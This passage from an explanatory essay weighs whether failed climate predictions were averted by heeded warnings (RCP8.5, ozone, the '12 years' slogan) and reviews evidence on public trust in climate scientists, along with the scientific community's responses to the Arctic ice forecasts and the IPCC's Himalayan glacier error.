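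Pielke's strongest evidence is that RCP8.5 needed about five times the world's proven coal reserves. But reserves include only known deposits worth mining at today's prices and with today's technology, so they can grow. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that in their new High scenario, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than current reserves contain, though less than the estimated total in the ground. Exceeding reserves is a good reason to doubt a scenario, but doesn't by itself make it impossible.

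Nobody can observe the world without climate policy, so Hausfather, Peters and Forster used the average of the published baseline scenarios, which gives about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The path under current policies gave 2.8°C in the preliminary data, and they count the 0.7°C difference as progress. Two other groups had made similar estimates of 3.5 and 3.6°C before the 2015 Paris Agreement.

The method could err in either direction. Pielke argues that all the RCP scenarios and their successors rest on the same theory of a return to coal. If so, their average is too high, and the 0.7°C figure overstates the effect of policy and technology. Hausfather and colleagues point out that many of the baselines date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean-energy costs, which would make their estimate too low. An average of scenarios is also not a probability, because nobody drew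 the scenarios at random from the possible futures.

Cheap solar power did much to make a coal-heavy century implausible, but the two sides disagree about why it became cheap. Pielke sees it as the continuation of a fifty-year trend. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026), he cites Jesse Ausubel's 1995 observation that the carbon intensity of energy had been falling since 1900 "without gloomy climate forecasts or dirty taxes". Hausfather and colleagues reply that governments helped create the trend through US research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and huge Chinese investment since then.

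They are probably right that technology and policy cannot be neatly separated. But a forecast is self-defeating only if people acted because of the warning. The American research began well before global warming became a political issue, and some of the gap has nothing to do with energy policy. In a 2021 paper, Pielke and three co-authors found that emissions were below the baselines partly because incomes grew more slowly than expected.

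Smith's claim is too strong, because the world was never likely to go most of the way from its current path to RCP8.5. The claim that policy made no difference is also too strong, because public money greatly lowered the price of solar power. A reasonable central guess is that policy and technology together account for two-fifths of the gap between the two paths (0.7 out of 1.7), but nobody has shown how much of that share is due to climate warnings.

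The warming once associated with the retired emissions path is still possible, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C of warming by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150.

### The ozone layer

The best-supported case of a heeded warning concerns the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would break it down. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out almost completely, and the global ozone layer did not collapse.

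In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting gases and production had grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The ozone hole over Antarctica became year-round, and similar losses spread to the tropics in the 2050s.

This counterfactual also assumes a growth rate that might not have lasted. At 3% a year, production would reach about ten times its 1987 level by 2065, so the figure for that year deserves some of the doubt that applies to RCP8.5's projected coal use. The 2020 figure is much less doubtful because it requires production to reach only about 2.7 times its 1987 level.

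The rest of the argument is much firmer than its climate equivalent. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements had established how CFCs destroy ozone, and the Antarctic hole had shown that severe losses could happen. Governments also restricted the gases explicitly because of the warning. The dispute over RCP8.5 is about how much coal people would have burned, which depends more on economics and politics than on chemistry.

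### The "12 years" slogan

Nobody can defend the "12 years" slogan as a warning that worked, because people have not heeded it. The 12 years were a deadline for action to meet a temperature goal. The IPCC's October 2018 report described paths that would keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, in which carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

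Headline writers and politicians soon dropped the goal and turned the deadline into a date for the end of the world. In May 2026 a Miami Herald editorial, *Climate alarmists call worst-case scenario 'implausible'*, referred to "decades of failed doomsday predictions" and then immediately quoted a 2018 CNN headline that gave the Earth "12 years to avert climate change catastrophe". Those 12 years ran to 2030, which was still more than three years away.

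Myles Allen had warned that the slogan would backfire, and Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge it openly. The slogan has some justification, since a temperature goal does limit how long emissions can stay high, and governments need dates to plan by. But those dates should be stated with the goal they serve and the odds of meeting it.

So far the IPCC's actual claim, that delay would make the 1.5°C goal harder to reach, has held up. The older low scenarios had emissions falling quickly from 2020, which did not happen, and Van Vuuren and colleagues now write that some overshoot of 1.5°C "seems unavoidable". In their Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century and returns close to 1.5°C by 2100 only with large removals of carbon dioxide from the air.

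Once a deadline has passed, people who believed it was the last chance may also conclude that further effort is pointless. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which finds that climate action has stalled for five years, already argues that the approaching loss of the 1.5°C goal is no excuse for defeatism. Cutting emissions still limits warming after any deadline, because each further tonne of carbon dioxide adds to it.

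### When can forecasters say that their warning worked?

Anyone can explain away a failed prediction by saying that people listened. The defence is credible only if the forecaster stated a condition beforehand ("unless countries stop making CFCs") and people then met it. It also needs a credible account of what would have happened otherwise, based on evidence that doesn't assume the warning was right.

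| Warning | Condition stated beforehand | Did people meet it? | What would have happened otherwise | Can the forecaster claim success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Unless CFC emissions stop | Almost entirely | A model based on tested chemistry | Yes |
| RCP8.5 | If there is no climate policy and coal use soars | In part | Rough estimates that experts dispute | Only for part of the difference |
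| "12 years" | Unless emissions fall by about half by 2030 | Not so far | Not needed, since the goal is slipping away | No |
| Nations lost to the sea | Unless warming is reversed by 2000 | No | No study supported the deadline | No |
| Famine in the 1970s | None, as Paul Ehrlich said crash programmes could not prevent it | – | Ehrlich had ruled out a rescue | No |

An account of what would have happened if people had ignored a warning is more convincing when forecasters write it down in advance. The new Medium scenario partly does this for climate policy, because it freezes policies as they stood in 2025. If emissions later fall well below it, researchers will have a baseline that was chosen before the result was known. They will still have to separate the effect of new policies from that of technology, which can keep improving in the scenario even though policies do not change.

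## Did the attacks change public trust or scientists' behaviour?

No study seems to have isolated the effect of failed climate predictions, or of attacks that cite them, on trust in climate scientists. Trust did fall among some Americans around 2010, and in many countries people on the political right trust climate scientists less. But party loyalty, the economy and dislike of climate policy explain these patterns at least as well as failed predictions do. The evidence that people hold back warnings for fear of being wrong is more direct, though little of it comes from climate scientists.

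### How common is the attack?

Researchers have counted contrarian arguments in large collections of text, but they haven't counted failed-prediction attacks separately. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) examined 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. It sorted the claims into five groups: that warming isn't happening, that humans aren't causing it, that its effects won't be bad, that solutions won't work, and that climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

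Thirty volunteers labelled sample paragraphs. The team used these labels to train a computer model, which found about 515,000 paragraphs containing a contrarian claim. The volunteers belonged to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments, so they knew the subject well but were not neutral.

Attacks that cite failed predictions fall mainly into the fifth group. One part of this group covers attacks on data, methods and models, and the other covers charges that scientists, campaigners and politicians are alarmist, biased or corrupt. "Al Gore said the ice would be gone" could count as either. Both parts also include many accusations unrelated to forecasts, so the group's size is only a rough upper limit on how common failed-prediction attacks are.

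Two later studies extended the method to other kinds of text. *Augmented CARDS* (Rojas, Algra-Maschio and colleagues, 2024) applied it to five million tweets about climate change. On an average day, about 15% of them were contrarian. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer model to speeches in the US Congress.

| Texts | Period | Attacks on the science, scientists or movement | Attacks on climate policy |
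|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian blogs | 1998–2020 | Largest group throughout | Second largest by 2020, and rising |
| Conservative think tanks | 1998–2020 | About level with policy until 2008, then second | Largest group since 2008 |
| Contrarian tweets | July–December 2022 | About 60%, a third of them conspiracy theories | Much less common |
| Contrarian claims in Congress | 1994–2024 | Much less common | Cost alone makes up more than a third |

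The figure for tweets is approximate because the model scored only about 54 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for recognising attacks on scientists and campaigners. But the overall pattern is plausible: bloggers and social media users mostly attack people and their credibility, while legislators mostly argue about cost.

Videos seem to be moving in the same direction as blogs and think tanks. For *The New Climate Denial* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI model to analyse YouTube transcripts. Claims that warming isn't happening fell from 48% of all denial claims in 2018 to 14% in 2023, while claims that solutions won't work rose from 9% to 30%. Attacks on climate science and the climate movement, together with claims that warming is harmless, made up about 40% in 2023.

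The timing of the attacks suggests that missed dates did not start them. Coan and colleagues' 2021 study found that around 2005 think tanks began to shift from questioning the science to accusing people of alarmism, bias and corruption. These accusations first peaked in 2006 and 2007, when *An Inconvenient Truth* came out and Gore and the IPCC won the Nobel Peace Prize. Wieslaw Maslowski did not announce his 2013 date for an ice-free Arctic summer until December 2007. Critics were therefore already calling climate advocates alarmist before missed Arctic predictions gave them better examples.

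Contrarian claims surged on Twitter when Joe Biden considered declaring a climate emergency, when Hurricane Ian hit Florida and when celebrities posted about climate change. Rojas and colleagues list 11 triggers for these surges. None is the passing of a predicted date, though some of the celebrities may have mentioned failed forecasts. Charges of alarmism in Congress rose sharply in 2009, during the fight over a bill to cap carbon emissions. Contrarians seem to keep the attack ready and use it when climate policy is in the news.

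### Trust after the stolen emails

The best-studied attack on climate scientists' credibility, known as "Climategate", concerned stolen emails rather than a failed prediction. In late 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference, someone released emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics said the emails revealed misconduct, but several investigations found nothing to support the charges.

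*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012) compares national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010 and finds significant declines in belief in global warming, the perceived risk from it, and trust in scientists. Its statistical analysis attributes part of the change to the emails. The loss of trust was mainly among people with conservative politics or a strongly individualistic outlook.

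In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, however, about a third of Americans remembered hearing or reading about Climategate, and 71% of those could not recall any details, so only about one American in ten could say anything specific about it. A vague impression of scandal can still lower trust, but the emails probably don't explain most of a nationwide change.

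Between the two surveys, unemployment also rose, an angry dispute over health care pushed climate change out of the news, and Americans lost trust in many institutions and leaders, not only in scientists. In June 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed the carbon bill, which made global warming a question about energy prices and government power.

The decline in the share of people telling pollsters that the world is warming may reflect a change in what people said more than a change in what they believed. Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010), in *Global Warming and Expressed Belief*, argue that such polls measure "expressed belief", a soft response that people base partly on their existing leanings. Their proposed explanation for the decline centres on policy. Someone who dislikes a carbon bill, for example, may express that by telling a pollster that warming isn't real.

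Failed predictions alone can't explain why trust fell when it did. In 2010 the dates in the best-known Arctic predictions were still in the future, and the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted had failed to occur some 30 years earlier. People may have remembered such older failures when they heard about the emails.

Belief in warming soon recovered. Legal Planet's *Attitudes Toward Climate Change and Environmental Science* (2012) discusses a December 2012 poll in which 78% of Americans said temperatures were rising. Opinion had shifted most among the roughly 30% who placed little or no trust in what scientists say about the environment. Scientists are unlikely to have persuaded these people. The weather is a more plausible reason, because 2012 was an exceptionally hot year in the United States. Belief in warming can therefore change without any change in trust, so polls about belief are a poor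 guide to trust.

### What happened as the dates passed

Americans did not become less worried about climate change between 2012 and 2022, when most of the dates predicted for the Arctic passed. In Pew Research Center surveys reported by The Journalist's Resource, the share of Democrats who called it a major threat rose from 58% to 78% over that decade, while the share of Republicans hardly changed and stood at 23% in 2022. If the failed predictions had badly damaged the credibility of climate warnings, worry should have fallen.

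The flat trend in Republican concern in Pew's surveys is only weak evidence that the failed predictions did no harm. Pew asked about the threat of climate change, not about trust in climate scientists. Without the attacks on the forecasts, Republican concern might have risen during a decade of record temperatures, and the flat trend could therefore hide an effect. Most Republicans were already unconcerned in 2012, so the attacks may have confirmed their view without changing their answers.

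Cues from party leaders are a strong rival explanation for the gap. Earlier research cited by Coan and colleagues suggests that these cues are among the most important influences on American opinion about climate change. In the congressional speeches Coan and colleagues studied, Republicans made 93% of the contrarian claims.

The effects of party cues and failed-prediction attacks are hard to separate because politicians often deliver both at once. When Donald Trump said the ice caps should have been gone by now, a supporter may have found the example convincing or may just have learned which side Trump was on. The supporter would give a pollster the same answer either way. To separate the two effects, researchers would need an experiment that varied the speaker and the example independently.

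### Trust in 68 countries

Climate scientists are slightly less trusted than other scientists in much of the world. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. The answers came from the November 2022 to August 2023 survey reported in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025).

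On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their trust in climate scientists at 3.50 on average and their trust in scientists in general at 3.62. Both scores are moderately high, and the difference is small. People trusted climate scientists less than scientists in general in 43 countries, about the same in 19 and more in six, including China.

People on the political right showed a larger gap on average. Right-wing views were associated with lower trust in 28 countries and higher trust in 16 others, and in both groups the association was stronger for climate scientists than for scientists in general. The failed Arctic forecasts were the same in every country, so they alone can't explain why people on the right trust climate scientists less in some countries and more in others. Differences in how often politicians and journalists bring up the failures could explain some of this variation.

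Ghasemi and colleagues suggest several causes, none of them failed predictions. Political leaders in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia have encouraged distrust, and fossil fuel interests have paid for misinformation. Earlier research found that conservatives have more trust in scientists whose work helps industry than in those who study the damage industry does. Americans also tend to see climate scientists as more left-wing than other scientists.

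The survey can't show whether bad forecasts damaged trust in climate scientists. The gap was largest when the researchers compared trust in climate scientists with ratings of scientists' competence, the quality a failed prediction should call into question. But the competence ratings were for scientists in general. People answered only one question about climate scientists, on overall trust, so their answers don't show whether they doubted climate scientists' skill, honesty or motives. The survey also covered only one period, so it can't show whether trust had fallen.

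### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Experiments on weather warnings offer the clearest evidence that false alarms can reduce trust. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 people decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer decision aid. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night cost much more. Some groups saw a higher rate of false alarms than others, meaning nights when the aid recommended salting but the roads did not freeze.

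People who had experienced more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers called the effect significant but moderate and said they knew of no earlier controlled experiment showing it for weather decisions. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. A forecaster who tried to eliminate a few false alarms might therefore gain little trust, and might miss a real freeze by being too reluctant to warn.

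Some researchers who studied real storms found that people respond less to tornado warnings after false alarms, while others found no clear effect for tornadoes or hurricanes. An experimenter can hold constant things that vary between real storms, such as how close the last one came and whether people could afford to leave.

Climate predictions differ from road-salting advice in two ways. Participants in the experiment saw many results, each immediately, whereas someone who hears a climate forecast may wait decades for the outcome and by then have forgotten who made the forecast. Also, every alarm in the experiment came from the same decision aid. A person who stops trusting that aid resembles a reader who stops trusting Peter Wadhams after his third missed date, but critics who use failed predictions against climate science ask readers to distrust the IPCC as well.

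A professional forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) feared that after some forecasts fail, "all forecasts get tarred with the same brush" and people dismiss reliable ones. Rode and Fischbeck, who collected predictions of climate catastrophe and counted the failures, had the same fear about climate science. Neither work measured whether failed forecasts make people distrust reliable ones.

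The nearest experimental evidence on such spreading comes from psychology, where many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the studies. *No harm in being self-corrective* reviews experiments on how the public reacts to such news. Hearing that other researchers had successfully repeated a finding tended to raise trust. In one experiment, explaining why so many attempts had failed made no difference to trust. In another, people trusted psychology less after reading about planned reforms, possibly because the text opened with the failures. News of a field's failures may therefore lower trust in the field, but the results are too inconsistent for even a rough estimate of the effect's size.

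A large American trial will test roughly the reverse of a failed-prediction attack. According to the research plan, *Preregistration* (2026), participants will read either one of 20 messages designed to raise trust in climate scientists or an unrelated text. One message is a news article about how accurately old climate models predicted global warming. Participants will then rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately, which respondents to the 68-country survey did not do. The team had collected no data when it registered the plan in April 2026. If the article raises trust, that will show that people care about climate scientists' track record, but not how much trust the scientists lose when people hear about a failed prediction.

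A 2020 experiment by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland points to a cause of distrust other than failed predictions. They found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that climate change called for new policies or changes in personal behaviour. Many attacks over failed predictions also object to climate policy, as when Stephen Moore listed Gore's errors and then complained about trillions of dollars in climate spending. Some of the distrust attributed to bad forecasts may therefore be a reaction to the cost of climate policy.

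Researchers could test this directly by showing randomly chosen people a real failed forecast, such as Gore's 75% chance of an ice-free summer, and varying whether they are told it came from a politician, a single scientist or an expert panel. They could then measure trust in the forecaster, in climate scientists and in the IPCC separately. If only trust in the forecaster fell, people would be separating the forecaster from climate science, as its defenders want. If trust in all three fell equally, scientists would have good reason to correct prominent campaigners who exaggerate.

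### Fear of being wrong

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten experiments and surveys with 5,342 participants for *Crying wolf*. They found that people were reluctant to warn about large but unlikely dangers because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. Participants thought others would call them alarmist and hold them responsible for wasting society's resources.

The pattern held for natural, technological and financial risks, and in both the United States and China. Participants in China worried about blame even more. Many participants said they would give up a quarter of a month's salary to warn anonymously, and they were willing to pay more for anonymity when the danger was unlikely. The 498 elected local officials the team tested in the United States were also reluctant to warn.

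The fear is rational in one sense, because most honest warnings about unlikely events look wrong afterwards. If 100 people each warn of a different danger that has a 5% chance of occurring, about 95 of those dangers will not occur, even if all 100 people were right about the odds. A critic who lists only those 95 can make the people who warned of them look foolish, which gives the next person who sees a 5% danger a reason to say nothing.

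This silence could also distort which warnings the public hears. If people who think a danger unlikely keep quiet, a larger share of the remaining warnings will come from those who are certain. Many of the catastrophe predictions that Rode and Fischbeck collected expressed no doubt, which is consistent with this. But Rode and Fischbeck did not study people who stayed silent, and confident predictions may instead be common because journalists prefer them.

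Caviola and colleagues mostly asked people to imagine giving a warning, so their results show how much blame people expect, which may be more than they would actually get. Unlike the participants, climate scientists have a professional duty to report what they find and colleagues who will defend them. The experiments make it plausible that attacks discourage scientists from speaking, but they do not show that this has happened in climate science.

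### Did contrarian pressure change the science?

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and four colleagues argue that it has. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, claim that contrarian arguments have "seeped" into the way climate scientists think and talk, even when the scientists know the arguments are false and are busy rebutting them. They propose three psychological reasons:

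- **Stereotype threat.** People who fear confirming a bad stereotype of their group try hard to avoid it. A scientist who keeps hearing that climate researchers are alarmists may understate a risk.
- **Pluralistic ignorance.** People misjudge what others think when a minority is loud. A scientist may believe that doubt about warming is more common than it is, and adjust to it.
- **The third-person effect.** People tend to think that propaganda influences others more than themselves. A scientist may give ground to a contrarian argument in order to reach the public, without noticing its influence on the scientist's own views.

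Lewandowsky and colleagues' main example is the "hiatus", the apparent slowdown in warming between 1998 and 2012. Contrarians said that global warming had stopped, and scientists then wrote many papers about the "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky and colleagues think these papers gave an ordinary fluctuation a status it did not deserve. In a statement from the University of Bristol, they said that contrarian framing sometimes leads scientists to "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

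Climate scientists disagreed about the argument. *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, published on Shaping Tomorrow's World, a website Lewandowsky writes for, quotes Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University saying the results "strike a chord with me". It also includes Lewandowsky's reply to a long critique by Richard Betts, who led work on climate impacts at the UK Met Office.

The gap between the models and the measured temperatures was a real scientific puzzle, so scientists would have had good reason to investigate it even if no contrarian had mentioned a pause. Their choice of the word "hiatus", which implies that warming had stopped, is better evidence of seepage than their choice of subject.

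The paper also argues from psychological findings about people in general. To show that seepage has occurred, researchers would need to compare scientists' private judgements with their public statements, or climate science with a similar field that has no organised opponents. Without such a comparison, they couldn't tell whether a cautious sentence in a climate paper came from outside pressure, a referee's request or the scientist's honest view of the evidence.

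Writers also disagree about whether stressing uncertainty helps contrarians. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* criticises Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Seepage*, and the historian Erik Conway for an earlier book that, it argues, helped to make talk of uncertainty count as denial. The article treats uncertainty as a reason to cut emissions, because nobody knows how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be. Lewandowsky agrees on this point, and writes in the Shaping Tomorrow's World piece *Seepage* that greater uncertainty should make people worry more. He and the article differ over whether a scientist who emphasises uncertainty is being honest about a risk or giving in to pressure, and the answer may vary between scientists.

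Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science* reports that climate scientists spend time and money answering claims that others have already refuted. Lewandowsky told the site that hate mail and complaints to scientists' employers are common, and that scientists who expect to be abused as alarmists become more reticent.

### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

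Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists were already too cautious for reasons of their own, because scientists tend to avoid dramatic conclusions. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They cite studies showing that the IPCC's assessments of the physical science had underestimated at least some important aspects of global warming. Their own cases include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. If they are right, scientists are biased towards understatement rather than the exaggeration that contrarians allege.

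Brysse and colleagues mainly blame the values of science itself. Scientists admire restraint, objectivity, scepticism and moderation, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. Unlike seepage, this explanation would apply even if nobody had ever attacked climate science, so an assessment that turns out too mild is not by itself evidence that the attacks worked.

The IPCC's 2007 projections of Arctic sea ice loss were far too slow, which supports the argument by Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists underestimate more often than they overestimate. But a few selected underestimates are weak evidence of a general tendency, as is a contrarian's list of exaggerations, and models have also overestimated some changes, such as the warming of the air high above the tropics. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that overestimates occur but consider them less frequent.

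Some climate scientists reject the broader idea that their field badly underestimated the problem. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, reviewer Alexis Berg of Harvard University wrote that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. The op-ed Berg was criticising said scientists had got climate change very wrong, which is a much stronger claim than Brysse and colleagues make.

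Even where scientists underestimated a change, caution is only one possible reason. A model that omits a poorly understood process, such as the breakup of ice shelves, may project too little change even if its builders are not cautious. To blame the culture of science, researchers would have to show that scientists had evidence for a more alarming estimate and chose not to use it.

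## How did climate scientists respond?

Climate scientists objected publicly to the early dates for an ice-free Arctic, but mostly on specialist blogs and years after Al Gore had made the dates famous. Responding was harder when the IPCC itself published a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC's chairman first attacked a report that contradicted the claim. The panel expressed regret within ten weeks but took four years to call the claim wrong.

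### Peers who rejected the Arctic dates

Gavin Schmidt recalls that scientists discussed Wieslaw Maslowski's forecast at several workshops after December 2007, and that opinions were "pretty sharply negative". The earliest public rebuttal he cites is a guest post that Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz wrote for the blog RealClimate in April 2012. Their group at the University of Washington runs PIOMAS, the model that produced the ice volume estimates Peter Wadhams and the Arctic Methane Emergency Group were extrapolating to zero.

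The scientists wrote that extrapolation can work only if the curve has some basis in physics and the record is long enough to average out natural swings. The exponential curve had no physical basis, because models project that the decline will slow as the ice thins. To test whether the record was long enough, the scientists used several runs of one climate model that differed only in their natural variability. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the years 1979 to 2011 in each run and extended it. The extended curves differed widely, although the physics and the greenhouse gases were the same in every run. This meant that 33 years of data were too few to extrapolate from, and Maslowski's 13 were far too few.

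The three concluded that highlighting only the earliest dates was "misdirected", and kept to older projections of 2040 to 2100. The end of that range now looks too late, since the IPCC expects an ice-free September before 2050. But they were right about the extrapolations, and they published before any of the best-known dates had passed.

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, took the same view in August 2012. Arctic News, a blog that backed the early dates, quotes its submission to a parliamentary inquiry in *UK Met Office keeps downplaying significance of events in the Arctic* (2012). The submission called extrapolating short-term trends in ice volume "not a reliable way" to predict ice-free summers. A Met Office witness had had less support for doubting that 75% of the volume had gone. The PIOMAS group estimated a 75% loss for September, and a satellite specialist told the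 inquiry that his data showed a recent decline at least as steep as the one in the PIOMAS model. The blog therefore had some reason to accuse the Met Office of playing down the melt, but not to reject its point about extrapolation.

At a 2014 Royal Society workshop, attended mostly by specialists but also discussed on Twitter, Schmidt asked Wadhams about the physics behind his curve. Wadhams admitted that it had no physical basis but still expected the ice to vanish in 2015. That year the climate scientist James Annan asked on Twitter whether Wadhams hadn't "already predicted 4 of the last 0 ice-free summers".

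Ed Hawkins criticised Wadhams at greater length on Climate Lab Book in August 2016, after *The Observer* printed another predicted date. He objected that Wadhams had never published the method behind his 2015 forecast. David Rose, a *Mail on Sunday* journalist whose own climate articles scientists had often attacked, welcomed the criticism in a comment. Rose said scientists had long given alarmists a "free pass", and that this double standard might be ending. Other readers replied with examples of errors that the *Mail on Sunday* had not corrected.

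### Did they speak up too late?

Keith Woollard, a reader of Schmidt's 2025 article, calls failed predictions the greatest obstacle to accepting the need for emission cuts. He wants RealClimate to "call them out when they happen, not rationalise them 2 decades later", especially when a public figure repeats one in a Nobel speech. In the article, Schmidt had addressed a different demand, that scientists should have kept Maslowski and Wadhams away from journalists and politicians. He called it absurd because "no scientist or group of scientists has that power", and added that colleagues had voiced their doubts loudly and produced better assessments.

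Schmidt is right that nobody could have silenced the two men. Trying would also have been unwise, because the standard models of the time projected ice loss that was too slow, and an outsider might have been correct. But Woollard was asking for prompt public criticism, and on that point he has the better case. The RealClimate post came more than four years after Gore's speech. It named the Arctic Methane Emergency Group but neither Gore nor Maslowski, so people who had heard Gore's warning might not have realised the post applied to it. Schmidt left the post out of his article until Schweiger reminded him.

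The forecasts were also less isolated than Schmidt suggests. He says they never got through peer review, presumably because no reviewer found the methods credible. But he also notes that Maslowski included his own forecast in a 2012 review article. A 2013 abstract reposted in Desdemona Despair's *Graph of the Day* (2013) lists extrapolation among three recent approaches "in the scientific literature". An outsider could reasonably have thought that experts were divided.

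There is some evidence that peers had objected earlier. Wadhams told the BBC in 2012 that he had taken his "share of ridicule" for his prediction. Richard Betts of the Met Office said in 2016 that the rest of the field had challenged such forecasts for many years.

Betts was commenting on the *Telegraph* headline that said "experts" had wrongly predicted the end of the ice by September 2016. The article did quote Hawkins on the danger of "crying wolf", but only after several paragraphs about the failed forecasts, further down than most people read. In Science Feedback's *When a sensational headline contradicts an article's message*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira suggested that an equally accurate headline would be that experts had said simplistic extrapolations "had little predictive value—and they were right".

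### Bets and forecasting contests

Schmidt says that some people bet against the extreme predictions, "quite successfully in retrospect". He gives no names, stakes or terms.

A bet can expose overconfidence because both sides have to agree on a date, a threshold and odds. Gore cited a 75% chance of an ice-free summer within seven years. Anyone who believed that figure should have been willing to risk up to $300 to win $100. A doubter who put the chance at 5% could have taken the other side at those stakes and expected to gain $280 on average (0.95 × $300 − 0.05 × $100). But a private bet doesn't influence people who never hear about it, and even a famous one may change little. Paul Ehrlich lost a public bet on the price of metals in the 1980s and went on predicting collapse.

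The Sea Ice Outlook is more useful because it is open and annual. It collects forecasts of September ice extent, from computer models to plain guesses, and publishes them before the result is known. Wadhams lost some credibility through it in 2015, when his entry was more than 3.6 million square kilometres too low. In 2016 he told *The Observer* that "most people" expected a record low, and Hawkins could use the Outlook to show that this claim was wrong.

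Contrarian forecasts can fail such tests too. A commenter on Skeptical Science pointed out that one contrarian blog's forecast for 2011 was off by about a million square kilometres.

The contest also shows that curve fitting can be reasonable. One reader of Hawkins's blog described his own model as "100% physics free" but said it had predicted new data better than Wadhams's model had. He used it to estimate that an ice-free Arctic was unlikely before 2033 but probable after 2051. He saw nothing wrong with curve fitting if people admit they are doing it and don't ignore their failures.

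A good score in the Outlook is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the ice in 2050, however. The ice in September depends on its condition that spring and on the summer's weather. Schweiger and colleagues cite a study which found that the starting condition of the ice stops mattering after about three years, and that predictions beyond that point depend on greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The Outlook could test Wadhams's prediction only because he had said the ice would vanish within months.

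### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 report said the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, saying they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres.

Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins traced the mistake in a 2010 article for Yale Climate Connections. The glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov had written that all glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by that amount by 2350. In April 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed the year as 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas. The IPCC's wording follows the magazine almost exactly.

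The IPCC's table of glaciers also repeats the magazine's arithmetic mistake. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but both tables list 135, the result of dividing by 21 years. The IPCC cited a report by the campaign group WWF instead of the magazine, although the WWF report has the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that an author pasted in some notes and a colleague later looked for a source for them.

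Reviewers noticed the problem before publication. *Climate change assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010), an independent review of the IPCC, reproduces their comments. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The chapter's authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one" and did not change the text. When Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research on glaciers that were growing, they said they had been unable to get it. The Indian government called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it referenced or deleted. The authors then cut material from the summary for policymakers, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

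The IPCC had glaciologists, but they were working on the physical science volume, and the 2035 error was in another. One of them, Georg Kaser, says he warned the panel in 2006. He told MIT Technology Review (*Climate change authority admits mistake*, 2010) that any glaciologist on the physical science volume would have caught the error by reading the other volume carefully. The magazine had recently repeated the 2035 claim and had to publish a correction.

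In 2009 the Indian government released a study suggesting that Himalayan glaciers were not melting as fast as people feared. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, called the study "voodoo science", according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*. Pallava Bagla, the journalist who wrote the article, had reported the study and questioned the 2035 date, and he says some scientists attacked him for it.

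On 19 January 2010 the scientists at RealClimate wrote that the claim was "not correct". AFP's *UN climate panel admits Himalaya glacier data poorly substantiated* (2010) quoted Pachauri still speaking hypothetically to reporters that day: "Let's say we slipped up on one number."

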